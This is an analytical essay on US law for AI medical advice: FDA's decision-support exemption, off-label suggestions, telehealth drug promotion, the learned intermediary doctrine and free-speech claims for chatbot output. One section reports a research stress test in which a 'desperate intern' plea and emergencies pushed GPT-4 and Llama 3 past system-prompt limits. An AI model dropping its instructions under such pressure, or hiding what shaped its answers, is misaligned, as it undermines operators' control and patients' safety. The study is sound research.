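For Cestramide, the vendor would therefore need to show the neurologist all three trials and the label's warnings. She would have time to read them, since preventing migraine is rarely an emergency. FDA does not consider the criterion met when a decision is urgent, partly because people under time pressure are more likely to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it.

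Language models also make independent review harder because their explanations may leave out something that influenced the answer. In the Mount Sinai study of drug ads, fewer than a third of the models' explanations mentioned the ad. FDA wants professionals to be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. The neurologist can check the trials the software cites, but she can't easily check why it chose Cestramide over another drug.

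### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued the current guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a version from 2022, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. The most important change concerns software that recommends only one option. Under the 2022 version, such software was a device. FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other criteria.

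Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA has not changed its reading of the statute. The software still fails the third criterion, but FDA is choosing not to regulate it. For now, the result for the vendor is the same as if the software met the criterion, but FDA can withdraw its leniency.

FDA also didn't define "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Covington notes. The vendor of the hospital system would have trouble arguing that Cestramide was the only appropriate option for a patient who had tried just two of the approved preventive drugs, especially when the trials conflict. But FDA's examples of qualifying software include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, even though doctors can often choose among several. FDA may therefore be applying the phrase more loosely than its wording suggests.

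Most of the other changes also favor vendors. The 2022 guidance treated software that calculated a patient's risk of a disease as a device, but the new one extends the leniency to some risk scores. FDA also now allows vendors to describe their methods in less detail and advises them not to overload clinicians with information. Gonzalez and Newberger thought FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they questioned whether it was now putting innovation ahead of patient safety. FDA made the changes without first asking for public comment.

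FDA's commissioner at the time presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI. But the guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a vendor might need to describe. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria.

### What the guidance implies about off-label suggestions

The guidance never mentions off-label use. Many of its examples stay within approved uses, such as a list of "FDA-approved treatment options for asthma" or drug advice consistent with the drug's current label. A cautious vendor might conclude that only on-label recommendations are exempt.

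That conclusion probably goes too far. The statute does not require a recommended use to be approved, and FDA gives other examples based on medical literature instead of labels. One program lists heart failure treatments according to clinical guidelines, and another matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed articles. Guidelines and articles often discuss off-label uses, and FDA doesn't tell vendors to remove those uses. The antibiotic in FDA's example has to be "FDA-approved", but the example doesn't require the approval to cover the patient's infection.

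The evidence for a use seems to matter more than its approval status. When FDA discusses what patient information a software product may use, it describes "well-understood and accepted sources" as reflecting knowledge that is widely recognized in the medical or scientific community and supported by evidence. Its examples include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and textbooks. An off-label cancer treatment in a major guideline would easily meet such a standard. Cestramide for migraine would be a borderline case, because its trials are published but doctors hardly agree on what they show.

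A vendor can't use the exemption to avoid the rules on drug promotion. FDA states that the guidance does not cover labeling requirements for decision support distributed by or for a drug company. If the maker of Cestramide ran the hospital software, the software might be exempt from device regulation, but its suggestion might still be unlawful labeling for the drug.

### Instructing a model not to act like a device

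A vendor could try to keep a language model within the exemption by giving it written instructions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this in 2024 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, using the May and October versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. Both models are now well out of date.

The instructions described each model as a decision support tool in a doctor's office and said it had no FDA authorization because it was not a device. It could only support a professional's judgment, not replace or direct it. The instructions ruled out giving a particular treatment, especially in an emergency.

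Each conversation had three steps. The researchers asked for advice on preventive care, then described an emergency, and finally pleaded for help as a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The emergencies, one for each of five settings, were cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, stroke and opioid overdose. The researchers ran each conversation five times, then repeated the test with 48 examples from FDA's 2022 guidance added to the instructions.

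The models' final answers on preventive care all stayed within the rules. Llama 3 sometimes began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. The emergencies produced very different results:

| Request | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, with or without FDA's examples | 100% device-like | 52% device-like |
| Intern's plea, without FDA's examples | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with FDA's examples | 68% | 76% |

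Adding FDA's examples did not reliably help, and Llama 3 gave more device-like answers after the intern's plea when the examples were included. Weissman and colleagues conclude that such instructions were not enough to keep the models within the exemption.

Whether software is legally a device depends on its intended use, which the researchers deliberately set aside, so the results don't show that either model was one. A high score isn't necessarily bad for patients. Telling someone to give naloxone for an opioid overdose counted as device-like, and a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have withheld that advice. The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is puzzling because their selected examples include Llama 3 recommending aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose. Aspirin is not a standard treatment for either.

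The migraine question is more like the preventive care requests, where the instructions worked. The researchers also raise a problem that would remain even if FDA authorized a model as a device. FDA authorizes devices for particular uses, but people can ask a language model about almost anything. A tool authorized only for epilepsy would itself be used off-label if it answered a question about migraine, even if it recommended an approved migraine drug.

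### Why patients' software falls outside the exemption

The exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals. According to FDA, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Its examples include a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from meals, blood sugar and planned exercise. Congress may have drawn the line there because of the independent-review criterion, since most patients lack the training to judge whether a recommendation is sound. A chatbot advising a migraine patient would not qualify for the exemption even if it showed the patient all three Cestramide trials.

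FDA doesn't necessarily enforce the device rules against every such product, because its other policies spare some low-risk software. Its early drafts on decision support also proposed leniency for some software for patients, but the agency dropped this in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026, according to Covington.

The five settings therefore divide mainly by who reads the answer:

| Setting | Reader | Could the exemption apply? |
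|---|---|---|
| Drug company's chatbot | Doctor | Yes, but the drug labeling rules would still apply |
| Ad-funded tool for doctors | Doctor | Yes, if the doctor can review all the important evidence |
| General chatbot | Patient | No, so its status depends on whether the owner intends it for treating disease |
| Telehealth company's assistant | Patient | No, and its role in selling treatment makes a medical purpose hard to deny |
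| Hospital record system | Neurologist | Yes, if she can review all the important evidence |

### ChatGPT Health and the value of a disclaimer

The owner of a general chatbot can argue that it never intended the product for medical use. OpenAI makes a version of this argument for ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026. The product draws on records people upload to help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore other health questions, but OpenAI's announcement said it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Weissman and colleagues describe such disclaimers as the reason FDA does not regulate most language models.

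In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that a disclaimer isn't enough to keep a chatbot from being a medical device. As with drugs, FDA can also consider a product's design, its distribution and what the company knows about its use. They expect people to ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI has not built in safeguards to prevent such use, they argue, the omission is a design choice that helps show what the product is for.

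A company can't keep its AI from counting as a medical device just by denying a medical purpose, as the *Carlson* convictions over synthetic marijuana show. The argument that missing safeguards prove intent is weaker, because it would also mean that the owner of an ordinary search engine intends it for diagnosis.

The products OpenAI built specifically for health are better evidence. A general chatbot that answers a migraine question has many other purposes, but a product called ChatGPT Health that reads a patient's records is much closer to a medical tool. FDA also assesses each function of a product separately, so explaining a word on a lab report might not be a device function even if recommending a drug based on the same report is.

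The disclaimer would be believable if ChatGPT Health answered the migraine question by describing the main kinds of preventive drug and suggesting what to ask a doctor, but much less so if it read the patient's records and recommended Cestramide by name. The 2021 limit on using a company's knowledge as evidence probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it was written for lawfully marketed products that health care providers use in unapproved ways.

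### FDA's two-axis risk scheme

On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might regulate devices built on generative AI. FDA stresses on its page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any change in policy.

The paper describes a way to assess the risk of each software function on two axes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels on the first axis, which measures how independently the software acts:

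1. It gives information without directing anyone to do anything.
2. It gives information that directs someone to act.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely on its own.

The second axis measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA, describes some of the FDA paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, although the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

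Neither axis depends on whether FDA has approved the suggested use of a drug. The Cestramide answer falls somewhere between the first two levels of independence, and its position on the other axis would depend mostly on the drug's side effects and what treatment the patient might give up. A well-supported off-label suggestion could therefore rank as less risky than an on-label suggestion for a dangerous drug. The two axes seem a better measure of danger than the drug's label, but they don't establish whether anyone is promoting the drug.

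The paper treats the difference between informing and directing as a matter of degree. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive, according to Innolitics. The same answer may also be riskier for a patient than for a doctor, because the patient is less able to judge it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) raises the concern that a chat can begin with general information and become more directive. A test of only the first reply would miss a chatbot that first mentions that Cestramide "may reduce the number of attacks" and, several questions later, tells the patient to ask for a prescription.

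Riskier functions would need stronger evidence. FDA is considering an approach modeled loosely on how doctors qualify, with standardized tests followed by checks in more realistic settings. One proposed test would treat false confidence about contested evidence as a safety failure. The Cestramide answer might do badly on that test because it omits the third trial.

### Who answers for the underlying model

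When a vendor builds on another company's model, FDA has to decide which of the two must prove that the product is safe. In the discussion paper, FDA proposes to evaluate the finished product as users would encounter it, "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies can build on. The maker of the hospital record system would therefore have to provide the evidence, even though an outside AI company trained the model. The owner of the general chatbot is both the model's developer and the product's vendor, so it could not pass the responsibility to anyone else.

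The vendor may know little about how the developer trained the model. FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on a model's architecture, where its training data came from and its known failures in health care, which vendors could then refer to in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorize the model for any medical use. Developers may see little benefit in filing, and FDA asks what would make the idea useful.

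A developer could also update its model overnight, and the hospital's software might then start recommending Cestramide more often without the vendor having changed anything. FDA asks how vendors should detect such changes, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward.

FDA has little experience with products like these. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics cites an apparent exception, an UpDoc product that FDA cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, which is much more limited than a chatbot that can suggest any drug.

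The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. FDA's final policy on drug companies' companion apps, announced the next day, leaves the device questions open. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warned that formal guidance could take months or years, since FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to key guidance only years later. The firm also noted that FDA's new discussion paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices. FDA left open whether it would need new powers from Congress, which is a separate question from any constitutional objection to reviewing medical advice software before its release.

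## When a clinic, hospital or telehealth company deploys the AI

FDA may expect the vendor to show that its software is safe, but the patient mostly deals with the deployer. How promotion law treats a deployer depends largely on what it sells. A telehealth company that suggests Cestramide, arranges the prescription and earns money on every bottle has nearly the same incentive to promote the drug as its maker. A hospital that sells a neurologist's time has much less incentive, although many hospitals also run pharmacies and earn a margin on the drugs they give.

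### When a telehealth company counts as a seller

Online companies were advertising off-label uses before chatbots could discuss them. Bloomberg Law's *Startups Are Hawking Zoloft and Beta-Blockers for Off-Label Uses* (2019) described Hims promoting sertraline, a generic antidepressant, on Instagram as a treatment for premature ejaculation. Another startup, Kick Health, sold the blood-pressure drug propranolol for anxiety. Patricia Zettler, a law professor and former FDA lawyer, told Bloomberg it wasn't clear to her "that this is totally kosher". The telehealth setting for Cestramide is much the same, except that an AI assistant replaces the Instagram post.

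The easiest case is a company that owns a pharmacy, buys Cestramide from a wholesaler and mails it to patients. The company clearly sells the drug, so its own intent counts, and the assistant's answer looks like labeling.

Many telehealth companies avoid this position. Polsinelli's *FDA Takes Aim At Drug Ads* (2026) explains that most platforms connect customers to independent clinicians, and independent pharmacies fill the prescriptions. The platform never handles the drug. Breitenstine (2024) calls this a regulatory gap, because platforms avoid federal advertising and prescribing rules by denying that they are drug companies or pharmacies, and some state telemedicine laws by denying that they are health care providers.

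The argument is fairly strong against the advertising rule, which binds only a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor. It is weaker against section 331, which also covers causing someone else to ship a misbranded drug. Suppose the platform's assistant recommends Cestramide for migraine, its software sends every prescription to one partner pharmacy, and it keeps $30 of the $80 the patient pays. The platform would struggle to claim it had no part in the sale. Foley & Lardner's *GLP‑1 Compliance* warns that online prescribing and fulfillment can make a company a "distributor" in the same way as a physical business. A platform that charged a flat fee for the consultation and let the patient choose any pharmacy would be closer to a clinic.

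The platform will also say that a doctor made the decision. That is a good answer if the doctor reads the patient's history, considers other drugs and sometimes refuses. If doctors approve almost every request within a minute of the assistant's recommendation, their approval looks more like part of the sale. Foley & Lardner advise telehealth companies to make sure prescribers, rather than sales or marketing teams, drive treatment decisions and automation doesn't bypass individual medical judgment.

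### How compounding changes the analysis

Much recent telehealth business has involved compounded versions of GLP-1 drugs, a class used for diabetes and weight loss. The best known are semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, and tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Pharmacies could compound both with fewer restrictions while they were in shortage. The shortages have ended, and Holland & Knight (2025) wrote that only pharmacies under section 503A of the drug statute, which covers prescriptions for individual patients, could still compound them.

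FDA does not approve compounded drugs, so they have no approved label, and no use of them is "off-label" in the strict sense. Suppose a pharmacy mixes Cestramide into a chewable tablet for a telehealth company's migraine patients. The main rules then apply differently:

| Rule | Approved Cestramide | Compounded Cestramide |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | Approved for seizures only | None needed if the pharmacy meets the conditions for compounding |
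| Adequate directions for use | A claim about migraine can lead to misbranding | Doesn't apply if the pharmacy meets those conditions |
| Advertising | Section 352(n) binds the manufacturer, packer or distributor | Section 352(bb) prohibits false or misleading promotion and names no responsible party |

Compounding therefore removes the usual basis for an off-label case, which is the lack of directions for the new use. Section 352(bb) applies instead. Congress added it in 2013, eleven years after the Supreme Court struck down the ban on advertising compounded drugs. The text published by GovInfo makes a compounded drug misbranded if its "advertising or promotion" is false or misleading in any particular. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Hims and Hers warns investors about potential liability for FDA-regulated compounded prescription* argues that a telehealth company, a technology platform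 "or any other person" can therefore misbrand a compounded drug.

Read that way, the clause comes closer than most US drug law to Europe's rule on independent advertisers. It would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot that wrongly told users FDA had approved a compounded drug than to a telehealth company that profits from the drug. "Promotion" probably implies some effort to sell, and the government would still have to show that the chatbot's owner had committed or caused one of the acts in section 331.

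These protections depend on the pharmacy following the compounding rules. One rule bars it from making, regularly or in "inordinate amounts", what are essentially copies of a commercially available drug. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reported in September 2026 that FDA had accused a major compounding pharmacy of doing this with weight-loss drugs. If the pharmacy loses its exemption, the drug may be an unapproved new drug, whatever the assistant says about it.

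### FDA's campaign since September 2025

In September 2025, the FDA began a campaign against misleading drug advertising. It sent thousands of notices and, on September 16, posted more than 100 letters to drugmakers and online prescribing companies. AP's *FDA takes aim at telehealth companies for promoting unofficial weight loss drug* (2025) called this the first federal action against telehealth companies for promoting unofficial versions of prescription drugs. Hims & Hers (formerly Hims) was among the recipients. The company had long argued that traditional drug advertising rules didn't apply to it, according to *FDA Cracks Down on Hims, Other Telehealth Companies Over Drug Ads*.

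FDA's 2025 warning letter to a Utah company, *directmeds.com, Inc. dba DirectMeds*, is typical. The company told customers on its website that compounded semaglutide "contains the same active ingredient as branded semaglutide". FDA objected that this implied the compounded product was the same as an approved one, which made the product misbranded under both the general rule on false labeling and section 352(bb). FDA also told the company that shipping, receiving and delivering misbranded drugs are violations. It thus treated a telehealth website's text as labeling or promotion, and the company as responsible for what happened to the drug, without explaining how the company's role met the statute.

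Polsinelli suggests that FDA may regard platforms, clinicians and pharmacies as a "common enterprise" that together causes the violation. No court has tested this theory in these cases. Warning letters usually aren't final agency actions, so a company normally can't challenge one in court until FDA takes a further step, such as seeking an injunction.

In March 2026, FDA announced 30 more letters to telehealth companies. It objected to claims of sameness and to companies putting their own brand on a drug, which implied that they had compounded it. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reported another 25 letters in June. *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that speakers at a health industry conference in November were still divided over compounding. Supporters said it lowered prices and helped patients who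 needed individualized versions, while critics worried about safety and effectiveness.

The campaign showed that telehealth companies can't assume FDA will leave them alone, but it is weak precedent for the Cestramide answer. In the letters, FDA mainly objected that companies blurred the difference between compounded and approved products. The letters don't settle whether a platform may truthfully tell a patient that an approved epilepsy drug might help with migraine.

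The rules may also be harder to enforce against an assistant than against a website. Polsinelli reports that FDA relies on AI tools to find violations. Such tools can read public pages and advertisements, but an assistant's answer to a patient appears only in her chat. To find it, FDA would probably have to pose as a patient, as Pennsylvania's investigator did with Character.AI, or obtain the company's records. Those records also create privacy risks. The FTC (2026) announced in November that five states had joined its lawsuit accusing Hims & Hers of sharing customers' sensitive health information.

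### Hospitals and clinicians who sell care

A hospital neurologist who recommends Cestramide for migraine is practicing medicine, and malpractice law holds her to the standard of a reasonably careful neurologist. Prescribing off-label isn't negligent in itself. If she has read the three trials, considered the remaining approved drugs and explained the uncertainty, her decision is probably defensible. It would be much harder to defend if she accepted the record system's suggestion without checking whether the patient was pregnant, since some epilepsy drugs can harm a fetus.

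Advertising can bring the hospital closer to promoting the drug. A billboard inviting people to "ask about Cestramide for migraine" is more promotional than advice to a patient whom a doctor has examined, especially if the hospital's own pharmacy sells the drug.

Now suppose the hospital puts the assistant in its patient portal, and the assistant suggests Cestramide without any clinician seeing the exchange. The hospital still has little reason to favor this drug, so the argument that it is promoting the drug remains weak. But because no licensed person has judged whether the suggestion suits this patient, the hospital can't defend the answer as its neurologist's opinion, and a state might ask whether the hospital is letting software practice medicine. An injured patient could also claim that the hospital was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the assistant.

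States can also permit AI to do some prescribing. Under a Utah pilot, an AI platform called Doctronic may renew prescriptions for certain drugs that are not controlled substances. Renewal is a narrower task than suggesting a new use, because a clinician has already chosen the drug.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

If Cestramide injures the patient, she may also sue its maker for failing to warn her. The maker will usually rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug company meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks for her. Reed Smith's *The learned intermediary rule*, a defense firm's account, adds that direct warnings from manufacturers would complicate the doctor-patient relationship. The rule has support in every state, and in 37 of them that support comes from the highest court or the legislature.

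The patient generally has to prove that the company's warning to the doctor was inadequate and that a better one would have prevented the injury. Many claims fail on the second requirement. In *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly*, a man sued over a stroke, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2026 because he hadn't established causation under the learned intermediary doctrine, as Hollingsworth's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026) explains.

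The doctrine assumes that a prescriber stands between the company and the patient. In *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic gave a baby an oral polio vaccine without any doctor weighing the risks for that child. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure the warning reached the family.

Promotion can also weaken the defense. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court allowed a jury to find that a company had promoted an antibiotic so heavily that doctors discounted its printed warnings. This is the overpromotion exception. New Jersey created another exception, for advertising to consumers, in *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), a case about a contraceptive implant. The court reasoned that a company that appeals directly to patients can't assume only the doctor needs a warning. Few states have followed New Jersey, and Washington's Supreme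 Court rejected the advertising exception in 2022, at an earlier stage of the *Dearinger* case.

In *Proctor v. Davis* (1997), an Illinois appeals court applied these ideas to an off-label use. Upjohn made Depo-Medrol, a steroid that the FDA had approved for injection into muscles and joints but not around the eye. Some ophthalmologists injected it there, and there was evidence that Upjohn had encouraged them by supporting research and helping to publicize the results. Proctor's ophthalmologist was giving him one of these injections when the needle entered his eye, and Proctor lost his sight in that eye.

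The jury cleared the ophthalmologist and found Upjohn liable. The appeals court upheld the liability finding because there was evidence that the company knew of the danger and had not adequately warned doctors, and a doctor who hasn't been adequately warned doesn't count as a "learned intermediary." The jury awarded about $3 million in compensation and more than $124 million in punitive damages, but the courts eventually cut the punitive damages to about $6 million.

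The parallel with Cestramide is closest if the maker's own chatbot recommends the drug to neurologists for migraine and leaves out a known danger. If a hospital's software makes the suggestion independently, the maker hasn't overpromoted the drug. But if the maker received reports that migraine patients were being injured, it would be wise to warn doctors, and FDA's policy on extra safety warnings allows this.

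### Two pathways for AI advice

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) examines whether the company behind an AI could use the same defense. It distinguishes AI that works through a clinician from AI that advises the patient directly.

In the first pathway, the hospital's software suggests Cestramide and the neurologist decides whether to prescribe it. The developer could argue that it owed its warnings to her, as a drug company would. That argument would protect the developer only from claims that it failed to warn, so a patient could still claim that it had designed the software badly.

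In the second pathway, a chatbot advises the patient and no clinician reviews the answer. That removes the reason for protecting the developer, which may then owe its duty directly to the patient. Etkin and Joralemon acknowledge that courts haven't settled whether strict product liability, negligence or some other theory would apply.

The first pathway rests on a questionable assumption. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on AI and misdiagnosis, objects that the doctrine assumes the physician is well placed to evaluate the product's risks. When a language model invents convincing evidence, a busy clinician may be less able than the developer to detect it. The Cestramide answer is a milder example because nothing in it would alert the neurologist to the missing third trial. A court should therefore be more willing to protect a vendor that shows its sources and discloses known weaknesses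 than one that merely tells doctors to use their judgment.

The second pathway fits a patient who stops a drug on a chatbot's advice better than one who still needs a doctor to prescribe Cestramide. Telehealth is the hardest setting to classify because a doctor signs the prescription but may only be approving what the assistant has already recommended. In that case, the patient could argue, by analogy with *Reyes*, that nobody made an individual judgment.

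Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) raises the opposite possibility, that an AI replacing the doctor might count as a learned intermediary. The drug company could then satisfy its duty by providing its warnings to the software, perhaps in a machine-readable format. This makes some sense if only knowledge of drugs matters, but the doctrine relies on a doctor who owes the patient a duty of care and whom she can sue for malpractice. A chatbot has no license and no such duty, so the patient could lose her claim against the drug company and have no doctor to sue.

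### Whether doctors must ask about chatbots

Etkin and Joralemon consider a different consequence more urgent. They argue that doctors who don't ask patients about AI advice may eventually commit malpractice. The argument has nothing to do with the learned intermediary doctrine, which concerns what manufacturers owe. It goes as follows:

1. Many patients now get advice about drugs from chatbots. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medications because of it.
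2. Some of the advice is dangerous. In one test, an older version of ChatGPT reported no interaction between the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart drug, although the combination can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure.
3. As such advice becomes foreseeable, a reasonably careful physician would ask about it.
4. A doctor who doesn't ask, and therefore misses something harmful, may fall below the standard of care.

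Hospital accreditation standards already require clinicians to ask what a patient is taking, including supplements and herbal remedies. Etkin and Joralemon worry that this question can miss, for example, a drug the patient is considering, a prescription she has stopped or a diagnosis she has reached with a chatbot. They suggest asking every patient whether she has used an AI chatbot for advice about medications or symptoms, and recording why the doctor accepted or rejected that advice.

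Patients have always arrived with ideas from websites and relatives, but Etkin and Joralemon argue that chatbots differ from these sources because they personalize their answers, tend to go along with the user, invite further questions and can sound like physicians. One study supports the last point, finding that laypeople couldn't reliably distinguish inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers. Etkin and Joralemon also write that patients resist correction of advice they have elicited themselves, but cite no study for this.

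What the patient intends to do seems to matter more than where the idea came from. A doctor who asks "have you stopped or changed anything, or are you thinking about it?" would catch most of the same dangers, whether the idea came from a chatbot or a relative. Asking about AI specifically may still help, because patients often don't mention it unless asked. In research on herbal and similar remedies, patients disclosed their use only about a third of the time.

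The larger obstacle is that courts in malpractice cases usually judge doctors by what other doctors do. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29% said no patient had ever disclosed AI use to them, which suggests that asking is far from routine. Courts occasionally require more than customary practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young patient a cheap, harmless glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people her age. A short intake question would also cost little, but few courts have followed *Helling*, which is partly why the case is famous.

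A patient would also have to prove that being asked would have changed the outcome. That is plausible if she had stopped a seizure drug on a chatbot's advice and would have said so when asked. It is much less plausible if the neurologist had independently considered Cestramide and would have prescribed it anyway. For now, asking is better understood as sensible practice that could become a legal requirement.

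### What contracts can and cannot shift

A deployer and a vendor can agree in advance who pays when something goes wrong. They usually do this through an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses, often up to a limit. Suppose a vendor promises to cover a hospital's losses from injuries caused by faulty suggestions, up to $1 million. If a patient wins $3 million from the hospital for such an injury, the hospital can recover $1 million from the vendor, and the hospital or its insurer must pay the remaining $2 million. A vendor may instead require the hospital to accept responsibility for every clinical decision, which shifts the cost to the hospital.

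Contracts can also reduce the chance of harm. Foley & Lardner recommend that contracts between telehealth companies and pharmacies state who handles each compliance duty and let each side audit the other, learn of regulators' inquiries and end the relationship. A hospital buying an AI product could reasonably ask for more, including notice before the model changes, access to records of its answers, and disclosure of any money from drug companies.

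A contract between a hospital and an AI vendor binds only the two of them, so the patient can still sue the hospital, whatever the vendor has promised. A neurologist can't transfer her professional duties to a software company, and an agreement about who pays is no defense to a charge of misbranding or taking kickbacks. An indemnity is also worthless if the company behind it can't pay, which is a real risk with young AI companies.

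MEDVi, a telehealth company that sells compounded drugs, received an FDA warning letter about misbranded drugs in February 2026, even though it outsourced much of its operation. Its founder built the business with ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools, and left the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance to two outside companies, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

Deployers may also try to limit their liability through the terms that patients accept. Lanphear, in *AI Enters the Exam Room*, expects such terms to be central to the defense of AI health tools, but warns that they may fail if the product's answers contradict them. A clause saying that an assistant gives no medical advice is hard to defend when the assistant recommends Cestramide by name and offers to book a consultation. Hospitals also face an older obstacle in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963). A California hospital had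 required a patient to sign away his right to sue for negligence before it would admit him, and the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce the release because someone who needs treatment is in no position to bargain.

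## Whether AI-generated medical advice is protected speech

When a state or an injured patient sues over a chatbot's medical advice, the defendant can argue that the First Amendment protects that advice, as drug companies have argued for off-label promotion. A sales representative's pitch is plainly somebody's speech, but a model generated the sentence about Cestramide and migraine, and perhaps nobody at any of the companies involved had thought of it before the patient read it.

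### Whose speech an AI answer is

The developer has the most obvious claim to speech protection. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, said that developers make expressive choices when they pick the training data and decide how strongly a model should push back. On this view, a developer that trains its model to discuss unapproved uses candidly resembles the editor of a medical reference book. But the developer made that choice about health answers in general, not about whether Cestramide helps with migraine. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told the panel that much of what developers do isn't expressive. A developer that calls the answer its own speech would also undercut any argument under Section 230 that the information came from someone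 else.

A hospital could claim the AI's answer as its own speech if it chose the medical references, wrote the instructions and displays the result under its own name. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court treated compiling other people's posts into a single product as expression. The claim is much weaker for a clinic that switched on a vendor's product with the default settings. A hospital may not want to win this argument, because a patient could then say that the bad advice was the hospital's own.

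The user typed the question and used the chatbot as a tool. Barthold compared restrictions on such tools to a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper, which would violate the First Amendment even though it isn't based on what the newspaper prints. The argument fits a neurologist who has a chatbot draft an article about Cestramide and then signs it, but it fits the migraine patient poorly because she asked the chatbot a question she couldn't answer herself.

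People may have a right to read the answer even if it has no speaker. Barthold's example was Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights, although Americans have a right to read him. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, agreed that the speech interests belong particularly to users. There is a precedent in drug law, *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), in which consumers challenged a ban on advertising prescription drug prices and the Supreme Court recognized their right to receive the information. But some pharmacists wanted to advertise, and Aristotle presumably meant what he wrote, so it is less clear that readers have a right to text that nobody meant.

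*Does AI have speech rights?*, a July 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, concludes that AI-generated text isn't speech. It relies on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, who argued that language models combine words according to probability, without any intent to communicate. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues the opposite in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), saying that assembling words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever technology produces them. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also argues that AI output is speech, not conduct.

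The argument from listeners' rights seems the strongest for medical answers, because it doesn't require finding a person who meant what the answer says. Whoever composed the answer, a patient can understand it, doubt it or take it to her doctor. One defender of this view told Bloomberg Government that without any protection, the government could require chatbots to recognize only two genders (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). It could presumably also order them to praise or disparage a vaccine. This is a good reason to keep officials from dictating the views that chatbots express, but a much weaker reason to protect a company whose chatbot has injured someone.

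### *Garcia* and the suits that followed

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She blamed the Character.AI chatbot he had been using. The companies argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) accepted half of that argument. Judge Anne Conway ruled that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which receive First Amendment protection, but had not explained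 why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

Conway drew on a question Justice Barrett had raised in *Moody*. If a platform's owner writes a rule removing posts that take a certain position, the software carries out a human choice. If the owner tells a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves the judgment to the model, it is less clear that a human has chosen to express anything. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

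The comparison is open to criticism because Barrett was discussing a model that deletes other people's posts, where the only possible expression is the decision to delete. A chatbot writes its own sentences, so its output is more plausibly speech. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the conservative think tank AEI, called the ruling unfortunate, and FIRE asked Conway to let an appeals court decide the question immediately.

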